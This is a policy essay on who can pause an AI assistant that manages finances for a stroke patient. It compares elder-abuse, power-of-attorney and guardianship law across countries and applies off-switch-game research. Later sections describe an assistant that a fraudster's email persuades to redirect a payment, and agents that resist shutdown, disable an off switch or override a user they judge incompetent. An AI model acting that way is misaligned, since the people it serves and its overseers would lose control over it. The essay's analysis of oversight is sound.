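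*Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) tested whether such a voluntary law affects reported abuse. Thirty states had adopted the law or something similar by 2020, in different years. The researchers compared the change in reported abuse after a state adopted the law with the change over the same period in states that hadn't. This comparison is valid only if states didn't adopt the law just as abuse was about to fall anyway. The researchers found that the timing of adoption was unrelated to earlier abuse cases or to the size of the older population.

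Reports of elder financial abuse to the Treasury fell by 3% of a standard deviation by the first year and 7% by the second. A standard deviation measures how much the monthly counts typically vary. Another draft by Carlin and colleagues puts the fall at 0.3 cases per county per month in the second year and 0.6 in the fourth, and the fourth-year figure amounts to about seven fewer cases a year in each county. Rice Business' summary, *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, attributes a 15% cut in abuse to the law, but the draft's figure is 15% of a standard deviation, which is less impressive.

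Reports could fall even if abuse were as common as before, because a firm would have nothing to report when a call to a trusted contact cleared up a misunderstanding. Carlin and colleagues therefore looked at crimes that local police had reported to the FBI. Financial crimes against older people fell too, and higher-value crimes fell most. The effect was also stronger where older people were more isolated, as measured by Facebook connections and the number of religious congregations. This is the best evidence for any arrangement in the table, and it concerns monitors who mostly had no personal tie to the victim.

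However, advisers aren't neutral guardians, because they usually charge a percentage of the money they manage and so earn more when a customer's withdrawal doesn't go through. For a $20,000 payment, a fee of 1% a year comes to about $14 over a 25-day hold, which is little incentive, but the fees would add up if the customer gave up and left the money there for years. Carlin and colleagues found no increase in regulatory actions against advisers, which is reassuring, though a customer who can't tell that a hold was improper won't complain about it.

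Ruth's savings are in a bank, and banks are less well covered. Only five states (Delaware, Kentucky, Texas, Virginia and Washington) expressly gave the new powers to all kinds of financial professionals. In December 2024, federal and state regulators issued a statement giving banks examples of good practice on elder exploitation. *2 Practical Ways For Banks To Battle Elder Financial Abuse* (Krebs, Hartman and Stabile, 2025) points out that the statement created no new standards. Britain went further in 2024 and let banks delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

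Under the US Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a bank that refuses a valid power of attorney can end up paying the agent's legal fees. Section 120(b)(6) lets the bank refuse if it reports, or knows that someone else has reported, a good-faith belief that the agent is abusing the principal. This exception was a concession in an act that otherwise pushes banks to cooperate. In NCCUSL's survey, 63% of lawyers had occasional difficulty getting a power accepted and 17% had frequent difficulty. If a bank is too quick to suspect agents, principals' care home bills can go unpaid.

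### Who may go to court

Section 116 of the same act lists who can ask a court to review an agent's conduct. They include the principal's spouse, parents, descendants and likely heirs, whoever makes her health-care decisions, protective agencies, and a bank that an agent has asked to accept the power of attorney. So can her caregiver and anyone else who "demonstrates sufficient interest in the principal's welfare". Ruth's neighbour, who has a key and does the shopping, would have a good chance of qualifying. New York's list has no such general category, so a neighbour there could normally ask for a review only if Ruth had named her as monitor.

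NCCUSL thought this broad standing might often be the only way to detect and stop abuse of an incapacitated principal. Most states that had rules on standing in 2006 already let anyone with a sufficient interest apply. Pennsylvania and Vermont instead left it to a public official or agency to apply, so a relative there depended on that office agreeing to act.

Broad standing makes it easier for families who were already fighting to take their disputes to court. A brother who resents the agent can challenge her over the care home, then over the sale of the car, and the agent may pay her lawyer from the principal's money. Under Section 116(b), the court must dismiss the case if the principal asks, unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the agent's authority. A principal who has lost that capacity needs other protection. NCCUSL suggested that a principal who expects a quarrel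 could excuse her agent in advance from liability for ordinary mistakes, though not for dishonesty or recklessness.

That seems a fair compromise, but no clause will fix two limitations of section 116. Most of the people on its list still have no right to see the accounts, and it covers only agents under a power of attorney. If nobody holds a power of attorney for Ruth, a neighbour who thinks her AI assistant is wasting her money can't use the section.

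England and Wales rely more on a public office. Anyone can report a concern to the Office of the Public Guardian, which investigates and can require an agent to explain the accounts, but only the Court of Protection can suspend or remove an agent. This arrangement spares relatives the cost of bringing a case, but it is slow. Miss Buckley's niece kept her authority for six months after the complaint.

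The court could have acted sooner, since it can make interim orders before hearing all the evidence. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the office works out whether there is a case. An office that receives thousands of concerns a year can't seek an emergency hearing for each one. But it could ask much sooner for a hold on unusual payments, which needs far less proof than removal, and finish investigating during the hold.

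### Germany's supervisor and Japan's

German law divides the four powers more carefully than any other system discussed here. Deinert's *Synopse BGB* sets out section 1820 of the German Civil Code, which since 2023 has governed when courts appoint a Kontrollbetreuer, a guardian whose only job is to supervise an agent. Courts do so when illness or disability prevents the principal from exercising her rights against the agent and there are concrete signs that the agent isn't following their agreement or her wishes. The supervisor can claim information and accounts from the agent, and the court can extend this right to outsiders such as banks.

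The threshold for suspending the power is higher. The court can forbid the agent to use it and make him hand over the document if there is an urgent danger that he will go against the principal's wishes and seriously endanger her or her property, or if he obstructs the supervisor. When the danger has passed, the court must lift the ban and, if the power is still valid, return the document.

Dismissing the agent is even harder when the power covers personal care or major financial matters. The supervisor can revoke such a power only with the court's approval, and only if keeping it would probably lead to serious harm that no milder measure would prevent. An agent who has kept poor records might therefore get a supervisor but keep the power. An agent who is about to sell the principal's house to himself could be barred from using the power within days, then allowed to use it again if he has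 a good explanation.

Requiring concrete signs protects the principal's choice, since people sign these documents partly to keep courts out of their lives. It also means that nothing happens until someone notices a problem. The court can appoint a supervisor on its own initiative, so anyone may write to it, but no one will write about a careful thief whose victim has no visitors.

Under Japan's voluntary guardianship system, a person signs a notarised contract naming an agent. The contract takes effect only when a family court appoints a supervisor, so no agent can act under it unsupervised. In a July 2026 briefing, Japan's Ministry of Justice reported about 17,000 new contracts in 2024, up from about 10,000 in 2015. But families made only 881 applications for a supervisor in 2025, according to the Supreme Court. At the end of that year, 2,833 people had a contract in force, about 1% of everyone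 under some form of guardianship.

Many of the unused contracts are unused because the principal's judgment is still fine. In 2021 and 2022 the ministry wrote to about 180,000 principals and agents whose contracts were at least three and a half years old and had no supervisor. Only 14% replied. Of those who replied, 85% hadn't applied for a supervisor, mostly for this reason.

More worryingly, when the ministry asked the people who hadn't applied what they would do if the principal's judgment declined, only 47% said they would definitely or probably apply for a supervisor, while 31% wouldn't, probably wouldn't or didn't know. Asked why, nearly half said their existing arrangement worked well enough. Others mentioned the burden of going to court, the supervisor's fee or a dislike of being supervised. Among relatives serving as agents, 32% didn't know they had to apply.

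The existing arrangement is usually an ordinary agency contract. In the ministry's survey of notaries, 58% of the contracts they had drawn up in May and June 2025 came with one, so the agent can start work at once and is meant to switch to the supervised contract later. An agent who can already pay the bills has little reason to ask a court for a supervisor. The supervised contract's official safeguards may therefore never take effect, although 63% of respondents in the earlier survey gave them as a reason for signing.

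Much like these agents, an AI assistant is already working when its user's abilities decline. A rule requiring it to have a supervisor from that point on would depend on somebody reporting the decline. The people best placed to report it may prefer not to, because the provider would lose money and the family would have more paperwork.

Japan changed the law in June 2026, and the reform must take effect within two and a half years. At present only the principal, relatives and the agent can ask the court to start the contract. The reform will let the principal also name someone outside the family who can ask, such as a friend who knows how she is living. It will also let a court supervise an agent directly when a separate supervisor is clearly unnecessary. The ministry's example is an agent who is an experienced lawyer with a good record of working for the principal and no dealings of their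 own with her.

The change brings chosen agents closer to court-appointed guardians. Japanese judges added a separate supervisor in 3.4% of the guardianships they granted in 2025 and supervised the rest themselves. Professional guardians need supervision too, because courts closed 26 cases of misconduct by them that year, with losses of about 160 million yen, according to Japan's Supreme Court. The number is small compared with the 260,000 people under guardianship, but it includes only detected misconduct.

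Giving an office the right to object achieves very little if objecting isn't part of anyone's job there. In the same statistics, mayors filed 10,139 guardianship cases in 2025, almost a quarter of the total, presumably often for people with no relative willing to file. Prosecutors, who can also file, filed two.

### When the principal is missing

Most of these arrangements are designed for principals who are ill. A German court couldn't appoint a supervisor for a healthy journalist whom a foreign government has locked up, because the law requires the person to be ill or disabled.

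England and Wales filled part of this gap with the Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017. Until then, nobody might have had authority to deal with a missing person's mortgage or cancel a direct debit. A court can now appoint a guardian for the property and finances of someone who has been missing for 90 days, or sooner if a decision can't wait. The appointment lasts up to four years, and the family can apply again. The guardian must act in the missing person's best interests, under the supervision of the Public Guardian.

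Japanese family courts appoint similar administrators for the property of absent people. They received 2,167 new applications in 2025 and had 3,160 cases open at the end of the year, according to Japan's Supreme Court. There is clearly demand for these administrators, though many of the cases probably concern abandoned land or houses rather than recent disappearances.

One objection to appointing a guardian is that some missing people left on purpose and don't want a relative going through their accounts. A guardian who could only suspend new payments would intrude less than one who took over everything. If an AI assistant is still paying the rent, that limited power might be enough for the first 90 days. The 2017 Act wasn't written for that situation and doesn't let families request a power that limited.

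### Beneficiaries who could never complain

Trust law has dealt for centuries with beneficiaries who can't object. A trustee holds property for somebody else's benefit, and normally that person can sue if the trustee misuses it. In 1804 an English judge gave the classic reason for striking down trusts that had no such person: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance." English courts made a few exceptions, including for pets, but a dog couldn't sue a trustee who ignored it and kept the money.

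American states have largely solved this problem for animal trusts by providing for an enforcer, a person who holds the trustee to the trust's terms. Under the model trust code that many states have adopted, the owner can name the enforcer, and a court can appoint one if the owner doesn't. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The animal may therefore have a clearer route to court than Ruth has against her AI assistant.

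The Cayman Islands go further for a special kind of trust, often set up for a purpose such as holding a family company. Only the enforcer can sue, even if the trust also has human beneficiaries. If the position falls vacant, the trustee has 30 days to ask a court to fill it. This rightly makes the trustee responsible for ensuring that someone is supervising them. An AI provider could accept the same duty and ask for a new contact whenever the old one dies or stops answering. However, whoever sets up the trust may pick an enforcer who is too friendly with the trustee, and nobody else can then sue. An enforcer for Ruth should therefore act alongside her relatives rather than replace them.

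Charities have no individual beneficiary with a clear right to sue, so in the United States the state attorney general enforces their purposes. Attorneys general have many other duties and often little staff for this one, and they may also have career interests in the outcome. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop a charitable trust from selling the Hershey chocolate company, which it controlled. The sale would have let the trust, which existed to support a school for needy children, diversify its investments, but people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs.

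Once England's Charity Commission has opened a formal inquiry and found misconduct or a risk to a charity's property, it can suspend a trustee or freeze an account without going to court first. This power would be very useful elsewhere. The Public Guardian, for example, can't do the same to protect a person with dementia. There are reasons for caution about letting an official freeze a family's money, but a short freeze with a quick right of appeal would have prevented much of Miss Buckley's loss.

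### Who could stop Ruth's assistant within an hour

Suppose a fraudster's email has persuaded Ruth's assistant to change the bank details for her care and send $10,000 tonight. Her daughter hears about it from the hospital at eight in the evening. These are the people who might stop it:

| Who | What they could stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with Ruth's password | Everything | Minutes |
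| The provider | Everything | Minutes, once an employee decides to |
| Ruth's bank | Payments from her account | Minutes to hours, if it has grounds and the right to act |
| Her daughter, with a power of attorney | Everything the document covers | Up to 12 business days, plus the time to produce a certificate |
| A court or public office | Whatever the order covers | Usually days to months |

The slow entry for the daughter comes from section 120. A company that receives a power of attorney has seven business days to accept it or ask for something more, such as her sworn certificate that it is still in force. It then has five more business days after the certificate arrives. This is reasonable for opening an account but too slow for a payment due tonight.

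Ruth's daughter could stop the payment by signing in as Ruth, as many daughters would, but the same password would also let her send payments. Asking the bank to stop the payment is a better choice. However, the bank can't stop the assistant from declining another scan, and it may see nothing odd about a $10,000 payment labelled as care.

That leaves the provider, which can pause the assistant without taking control of it. The provider currently has no good way to tell whether a caller is a worried daughter or a thief who wants Ruth's fraud alerts turned off. Ruth could solve most of that problem by naming someone in advance. The provider could verify that person beforehand and let them suspend new payments and changes to bank details, but not spend anything or see Ruth's letters. The pause could end after 15 days, like a broker's hold, unless someone with proper authority extended it. OpenAI's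 one-hour target shows that an AI company can plan for employees to assess urgent alarms, at least when the danger is suicide.

Because this power can only stop things, Ruth could give it to people she wouldn't trust with her money. Her daughter could block the neighbour's $900 and the neighbour could block the daughter's $20,000. They might also block each other out of spite, so neither should be able to renew a pause without convincing somebody else. A friend who wants nothing from Ruth would still be a better choice.

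Ruth named nobody to act for her before her stroke. In British Columbia, she might still be able to name someone, even while confused. An adult there can sign a basic representation agreement even if she can't make a contract or manage routine finances. The factors are whether she can show what she wants, express approval or disapproval of people, and understand that the representative may make choices affecting her, and whether she trusts the representative. An agreement naming her daughter would normally need a monitor, and the neighbour is old enough to serve as one. In most American states, Ruth would need more capacity than that to sign a power of attorney. She doesn't have it now, so only people who work for the company that runs the assistant can lawfully stop it tonight.

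## What the agent should do when nobody can correct it

Until somebody with authority takes over, Ruth's assistant has to decide what to do about each bill, delivery and offer that arrives. Doing nothing can hurt her too. Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which an agent decides whether to let a person stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a human and a robot. The robot's only goal is the human's good, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, propose the act and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

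If the human allows every act that is good for her and stops every bad one, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the act could be either good or bad for her, because she will stop the act if it would harm her. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch even if nobody has ordered it to, since her choice gives it information about what she wants.

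Suppose Ruth's assistant is deciding whether to hire the roofer. The job is equally likely to be worth 10 to her, because the roof leaks, or −8, because he is a fraud. The units could be thousands of dollars. Hiring him at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. A perfect judge would let the good job go ahead and stop the bad one, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the judge gets it wrong with probability e, whichever kind of job it is, waiting for her answer is worth

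0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 8 × e = 5 − 9e

| Who decides | Average value to Ruth |
|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 5.0 |
| A judge who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 |
| A judge who errs 4/9 of the time (about 44%) | 1.0 |
| Nobody, and the assistant reads silence as consent | 1.0 |
| A judge who errs half the time | 0.5 |
| Nobody, and the assistant reads silence as refusal | 0.0 |

The off-switch game has no move for a human who doesn't answer, so the weight an agent gives to silence depends on its designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do consider a human whose decision to press the switch is unrelated to whether the robot's action is good, and the robot never gains by waiting for that decision. Messaging a woman in a coma is much the same. It looks respectful, but it doesn't improve on what the assistant would have done without asking.

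A substitute who errs 20% of the time adds 2.2 compared with treating silence as consent, and 3.2 compared with treating it as refusal. If the units are thousands of dollars, those gains of $2,200 and $3,200 would far exceed the $180 cost of a professional who charged $60 an hour and spent three hours on the roofer.

Waiting for Ruth to recover may also be worthwhile. If the roofer's offer stays open, Ruth has a probability q of regaining perfect judgment in the meantime, and the assistant turns him down if she doesn't, then waiting is worth 5q. That beats hiring him now if q is above 20%, and beats the substitute if q is above 64%. A leak that gets worse every week would raise both thresholds.

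### When the agent grades its own user

On these numbers, an agent that wants the best for Ruth should ignore her if she errs more than 4/9 of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept a similar conclusion in an extreme case. Their example is a self-driving car with a small child as its only passenger, on the way to nursery school. They think a responsible designer wouldn't give that child a button that stops the car. They add that this argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. It also shouldn't apply to a stroke patient who has lost only her speech.

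Their general result assumes that the agent's belief about the act's value follows a bell curve. The benefit of waiting, compared with the agent's best alternative, is then

σ² × s − |μ| × c

where σ² is the variance of the agent's belief, s is how strongly the human's approval rises with the act's true value, μ is the agent's average estimate of that value, and c is the chance that she overrules its best guess. More doubt on the agent's side makes waiting more attractive. A human whose answers hardly track what is good for her makes it less so.

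The agent's confidence can matter more than the human's competence. If the assistant is 90% sure that the roofer is honest, hiring him at once is worth 8.2, and waiting for a person's decision is worth 9 − 9.8e, where e is that person's error rate. The assistant should then ignore anyone who errs more than about 8% of the time, including the substitute who was so valuable before. If the assistant is overconfident and the true odds are still even, bypassing the substitute leaves Ruth worse off by 2.2 on average.

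The assistant estimates both numbers itself, which puts Ruth at risk. When she tells it to stop paying her daughter and gives a different reason each time, even a loyal assistant could conclude that she errs half the time and that her objection is worth less than its own judgment. If she then protests that her mind is fine, the assistant may treat that as another error. Most alarms about lost capacity are likely to be false, so if an agent acted on its own alarms, most of the people it stopped listening to would still be able to judge well.

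An agent may reasonably use a low estimate of Ruth's competence to refuse a risky request or to look for a second judge, but it shouldn't use the estimate to override her when she says stop. She loses 10 in the example when she stops a good act, but somebody can often restart what she stopped. When stopping is dangerous, as when she refuses her medicine, the agent should get a person to her quickly rather than decide that her refusal doesn't count.

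### Later work on the game

Some later papers weaken the case for obedience. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and three of the game's original authors on humans who aren't perfectly rational. An agent that infers what such a human wants can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. That would help with the morning scan that the assistant declined because of Ruth's rule about early appointments. But inferring what Ruth wants requires a good model of her, and the assistant will have fewer chances to correct its model once she stops answering.

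*The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. An assistant that reads all of Ruth's mail will often know things that her daughter doesn't, so it may expect the daughter's veto to be a mistake. The obvious remedy is to show the daughter the relevant letter before she decides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that their result depends on the assumption that the human is the agent's only source of information about its goal. An agent with another source, such as years of Ruth's emails, might disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

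Researchers have also disagreed about how to represent a human who judges badly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rebuilt the game with more formal tools. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the 2017 version treats an irrational human as someone who tries to make things worse for herself. In the 2025 version, the human sends the robot a message about her preferences and has no incentive to lie. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) gives the human a fixed probability of acting rationally, which is close to the error rate in the roofing example. None of these fits Ruth well in the first days after her stroke, when she is more absent than irrational.

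*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to every act the robot can choose. It requires the robot not to block or cause its own shutdown, and to keep working effectively otherwise. The ban on causing shutdown matters because an assistant that could avoid blame by switching itself off might do so just when Ruth's affairs became difficult.

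The original game covers a single decision and assumes the robot has no interests except the human's. An assistant whose provider earns commissions violates that assumption, and its estimate of an act's value may be too high from the start. Making the assistant less certain of that estimate would help only up to a point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of acts it can choose from.

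### Stopping, carrying on or handing over

Suppose Ruth also has diabetes. The assistant orders her insulin every month for $35, and it pays $140 a month to rent a storage unit that holds her parents' furniture. While she is in hospital, a buyer offers $400,000 for her house, about $50,000 more than it would normally fetch, and wants an answer by Friday. Here is how five possible rules for the assistant would treat the insulin, the rent and the offer:

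| Rule | Insulin order | Storage rent | Offer for the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | Not sent | Unpaid | Not accepted |
| Continue routine, reversible acts | Sent, if the prescription still stands | Paid | Not accepted |
| Let authority expire after 90 days | Sent until then | Paid until then | Could be accepted before then |
| Hand over to a named person | That person decides | That person decides | That person decides, with legal authority to sell |
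| Act only in emergencies | Sent if she would otherwise run out | Paid only if the furniture is at risk | Not accepted |

Stopping everything is the easiest rule to check, and it would prevent most of the harm that a captured or deceived assistant could do. It is the right rule for the house. But if the assistant stops everything, the storage company may eventually auction the furniture, and Ruth could come home on a Friday evening to find no insulin in the fridge. A provider that invites people to rely on its assistant can't avoid responsibility for these outcomes by saying the assistant did nothing.

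The agent does much better to continue only routine and reversible acts. An act is routine if Ruth chose the recipient, the purpose and the usual amount while she could still judge. It is reversible if somebody other than Ruth can reverse it, since she can't return a parcel or dispute a charge. Taken literally, the reversibility requirement would rule out buying her insulin, because a pharmacy generally won't take medicine back. The agent should therefore compare the harm from an unnecessary purchase with the harm from a missed one. An unnecessary box of insulin wastes $35, while a missing one could put her back in hospital.

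The assistant should still check with the pharmacy or the hospital that the prescription hasn't changed, as it should have done with the blood-pressure drug. Routine payments need a yearly limit as well as a limit on each one, because a useless subscription at $15 a month costs $540 over three years.

### Authority that expires

Under an expiring authority, the assistant loses its powers on a set date unless somebody renews them. This works even if nobody notices that Ruth is ill. If she has a stroke the day after confirming, the assistant runs for at most 89 more days if she has to confirm every 90 days, or 29 if she has to confirm every 30.

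Short renewal periods make it more likely that someone who is well but forgetful will let the agent's authority lapse by accident. If Ruth has a 5% chance of missing any one renewal, she has a 46% chance of an accidental lapse within a year if renewals are monthly, and 19% if they are quarterly. People who have to renew often also get used to pressing "yes" without thinking. Like an inactivity timer, an expiry date gives little protection against slow decline.

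An expiry date limits how long the assistant may act, but not what it may do in the meantime. With 80 days left, it could still accept the offer for the house. And if everything stops on day 90, the insulin stops too. A missed renewal should therefore end the assistant's power to make new decisions and alert whomever Ruth chose, while the payments she fixed in advance continue for longer.

Someone has to be responsible for the assistant during that longer period. Ferreira calls an agent's authority to act for its principal a mandate. When no principal has an operative mandate, Ferreira holds the agent's current owner responsible, meaning whoever keeps it running. On that view, a provider that kept the assistant running after Ruth's authority had expired could not attribute its acts to her, so it would have a good reason to find out what had happened to her.

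Handing over to a named person is the only one of these rules that restores a judge. For the roofer, it is worth 3.2 if that person errs 20% of the time, but errors in one direction can reduce this value more than errors in the other. A judge who approves everything is worth 1, the same as having no judge and treating silence as consent. Ruth's daughter might consider the house offer carefully, or she might be swayed by the $400,000 she will one day inherit. The assistant also needs to know what to do if she doesn't reply. It could try a second person after two days and keep to routine acts in the meantime.

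### Emergencies

Courts have long had to decide when one person may act for another who can't be consulted. In English law, the doctrine of agency of necessity developed largely from shipping cases. A captain in a foreign port with a rotting cargo couldn't ask its owners what to do, so the law let him sell it. The agent has to show that he couldn't practicably get instructions in time, that the act was necessary and not just convenient, and that he acted reasonably and in good faith for the owner.

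The courts have applied these conditions strictly. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), nobody collected a horse from the station, so the railway put it in a stable and recovered the cost from its owner. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway sold a delayed load of tomatoes that had begun to spoil, and had to pay damages because it could have contacted the owner first.

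*Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924) is the closest case to that of an agent whose principal cannot be reached. A Romanian merchant had bought furs through agents in London, who sold them after the First World War cut off contact with him. The court held the agents liable because they could have stored the furs until the war ended and had not acted in good faith.

American law gives existing agents a similar power. Under the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of agency law, an agent who meets an unforeseen situation and can't practicably reach the principal may do what he reasonably believes is necessary to save her from substantial loss. The power covers only the interests she put in his charge.

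English judges have extended the defence of necessity to those who care for people who can't decide for themselves. In *In re F*, a 1989 case about the sterilisation of a woman with a severe mental disability, Lord Goff gave the example of an elderly person who can't speak or move after a stroke. Relatives and neighbours may lawfully look after such a person for as long as the need lasts. But necessity doesn't excuse someone who interferes when a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, or who goes against the known wishes of the person being helped, if that person is capable of forming them rationally.

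Civil-law countries are more generous to people who step in. Under the Roman doctrine of *negotiorum gestio* (management of another's affairs), someone who props up an absent neighbour's collapsing wall can claim back the cost. The Roman jurist Ulpian allowed the claim even if the building later burned down, because the work was useful when the helper did it. It makes sense to judge an assistant the same way, so an order for insulin wouldn't be wrong just because the hospital turned out to have supplied it.

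The doctrine also puts duties on the person who steps in, called the manager. Under the German Civil Code, the manager must follow the owner's interests and her actual or presumed wishes, tell her as soon as practicable, and wait for her decision unless delay would be dangerous. A manager who should have known that she didn't want the help is liable for the damage it causes, even if he did the job carefully. The French code requires him to continue until the owner or her successor can take over. Louisiana law requires him to reasonably believe that the owner would approve.

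The insulin order would pass most of these tests if Ruth were about to leave hospital and nobody else had arranged a supply. The rent isn't an emergency this month, but it becomes one when the storage company gives notice of an auction. The offer for the house never becomes an emergency, because necessity allows an agent to prevent a loss but not to pursue a gain. If the assistant turned the offer down, Ruth would miss a $50,000 gain but still have a house worth $350,000. She had also told the assistant never to sell.

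An AI assistant isn't a person, so these doctrines don't protect it, though a court might treat its provider as the person who stepped in. The more serious problem is that fraudsters invent emergencies. A ship's captain could inspect the cargo, but an assistant may have only a message saying that the clinic needs $20,000 tonight. The assistant should therefore confirm an emergency through a source that the message didn't supply. Its emergency powers should be limited to a short list of acts, such as calling an ambulance or ordering a current prescription, and should not include paying someone new.

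### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI added rules for agents to its published guidelines in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The October version of those guidelines, the *Model Spec* (2025), required the assistant and the user to share a clear understanding of which goals the assistant could pursue, what it could spend and when it had to pause for approval. Every agreement had to include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant would stop until someone confirmed a new agreement.

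The timer is the strictest form of expiring authority. It would have stopped Ruth's assistant from working for years on old instructions, but it would also have stopped the insulin, and she couldn't have confirmed a new agreement from her hospital bed. The same rules barred the assistant from going beyond the agreement even when doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest, which rules out *negotiorum gestio*. This is defensible for software that strangers can fool, but any emergency powers must then be in the agreement before the emergency.

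OpenAI's rules also favoured reversible acts, especially those the assistant could reverse itself without relying on the user. That preference suits Ruth well. Before an irreversible step, the assistant was supposed to prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by recording what it had done and how to undo it. A daughter who took over halfway through a dispute with an insurer would need that record.

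OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that users can now override the section on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. He thought the change regrettable, though it may make little practical difference. Under the new version, a careless instruction from Ruth to stop asking about side effects could remain in force after she can no longer withdraw it.

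The new version also requires the model to support correction and shutdown, and not to treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The second requirement rightly rules out hiring the roofer just because the model predicts she would decide to. But OpenAI instead asks the model to help the user reflect, which it can't do for a woman who is unable to answer.

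Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude not to take high-stakes autonomous actions that the people it answers to have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The assistant can still apply this test when nobody can ask Ruth, because a strong reason to think she would refuse is enough to stop a sale of her house. But the test doesn't imply that the assistant may sell whenever it expects her to agree, and it doesn't settle who should decide when the assistant can't tell what she would have wanted.
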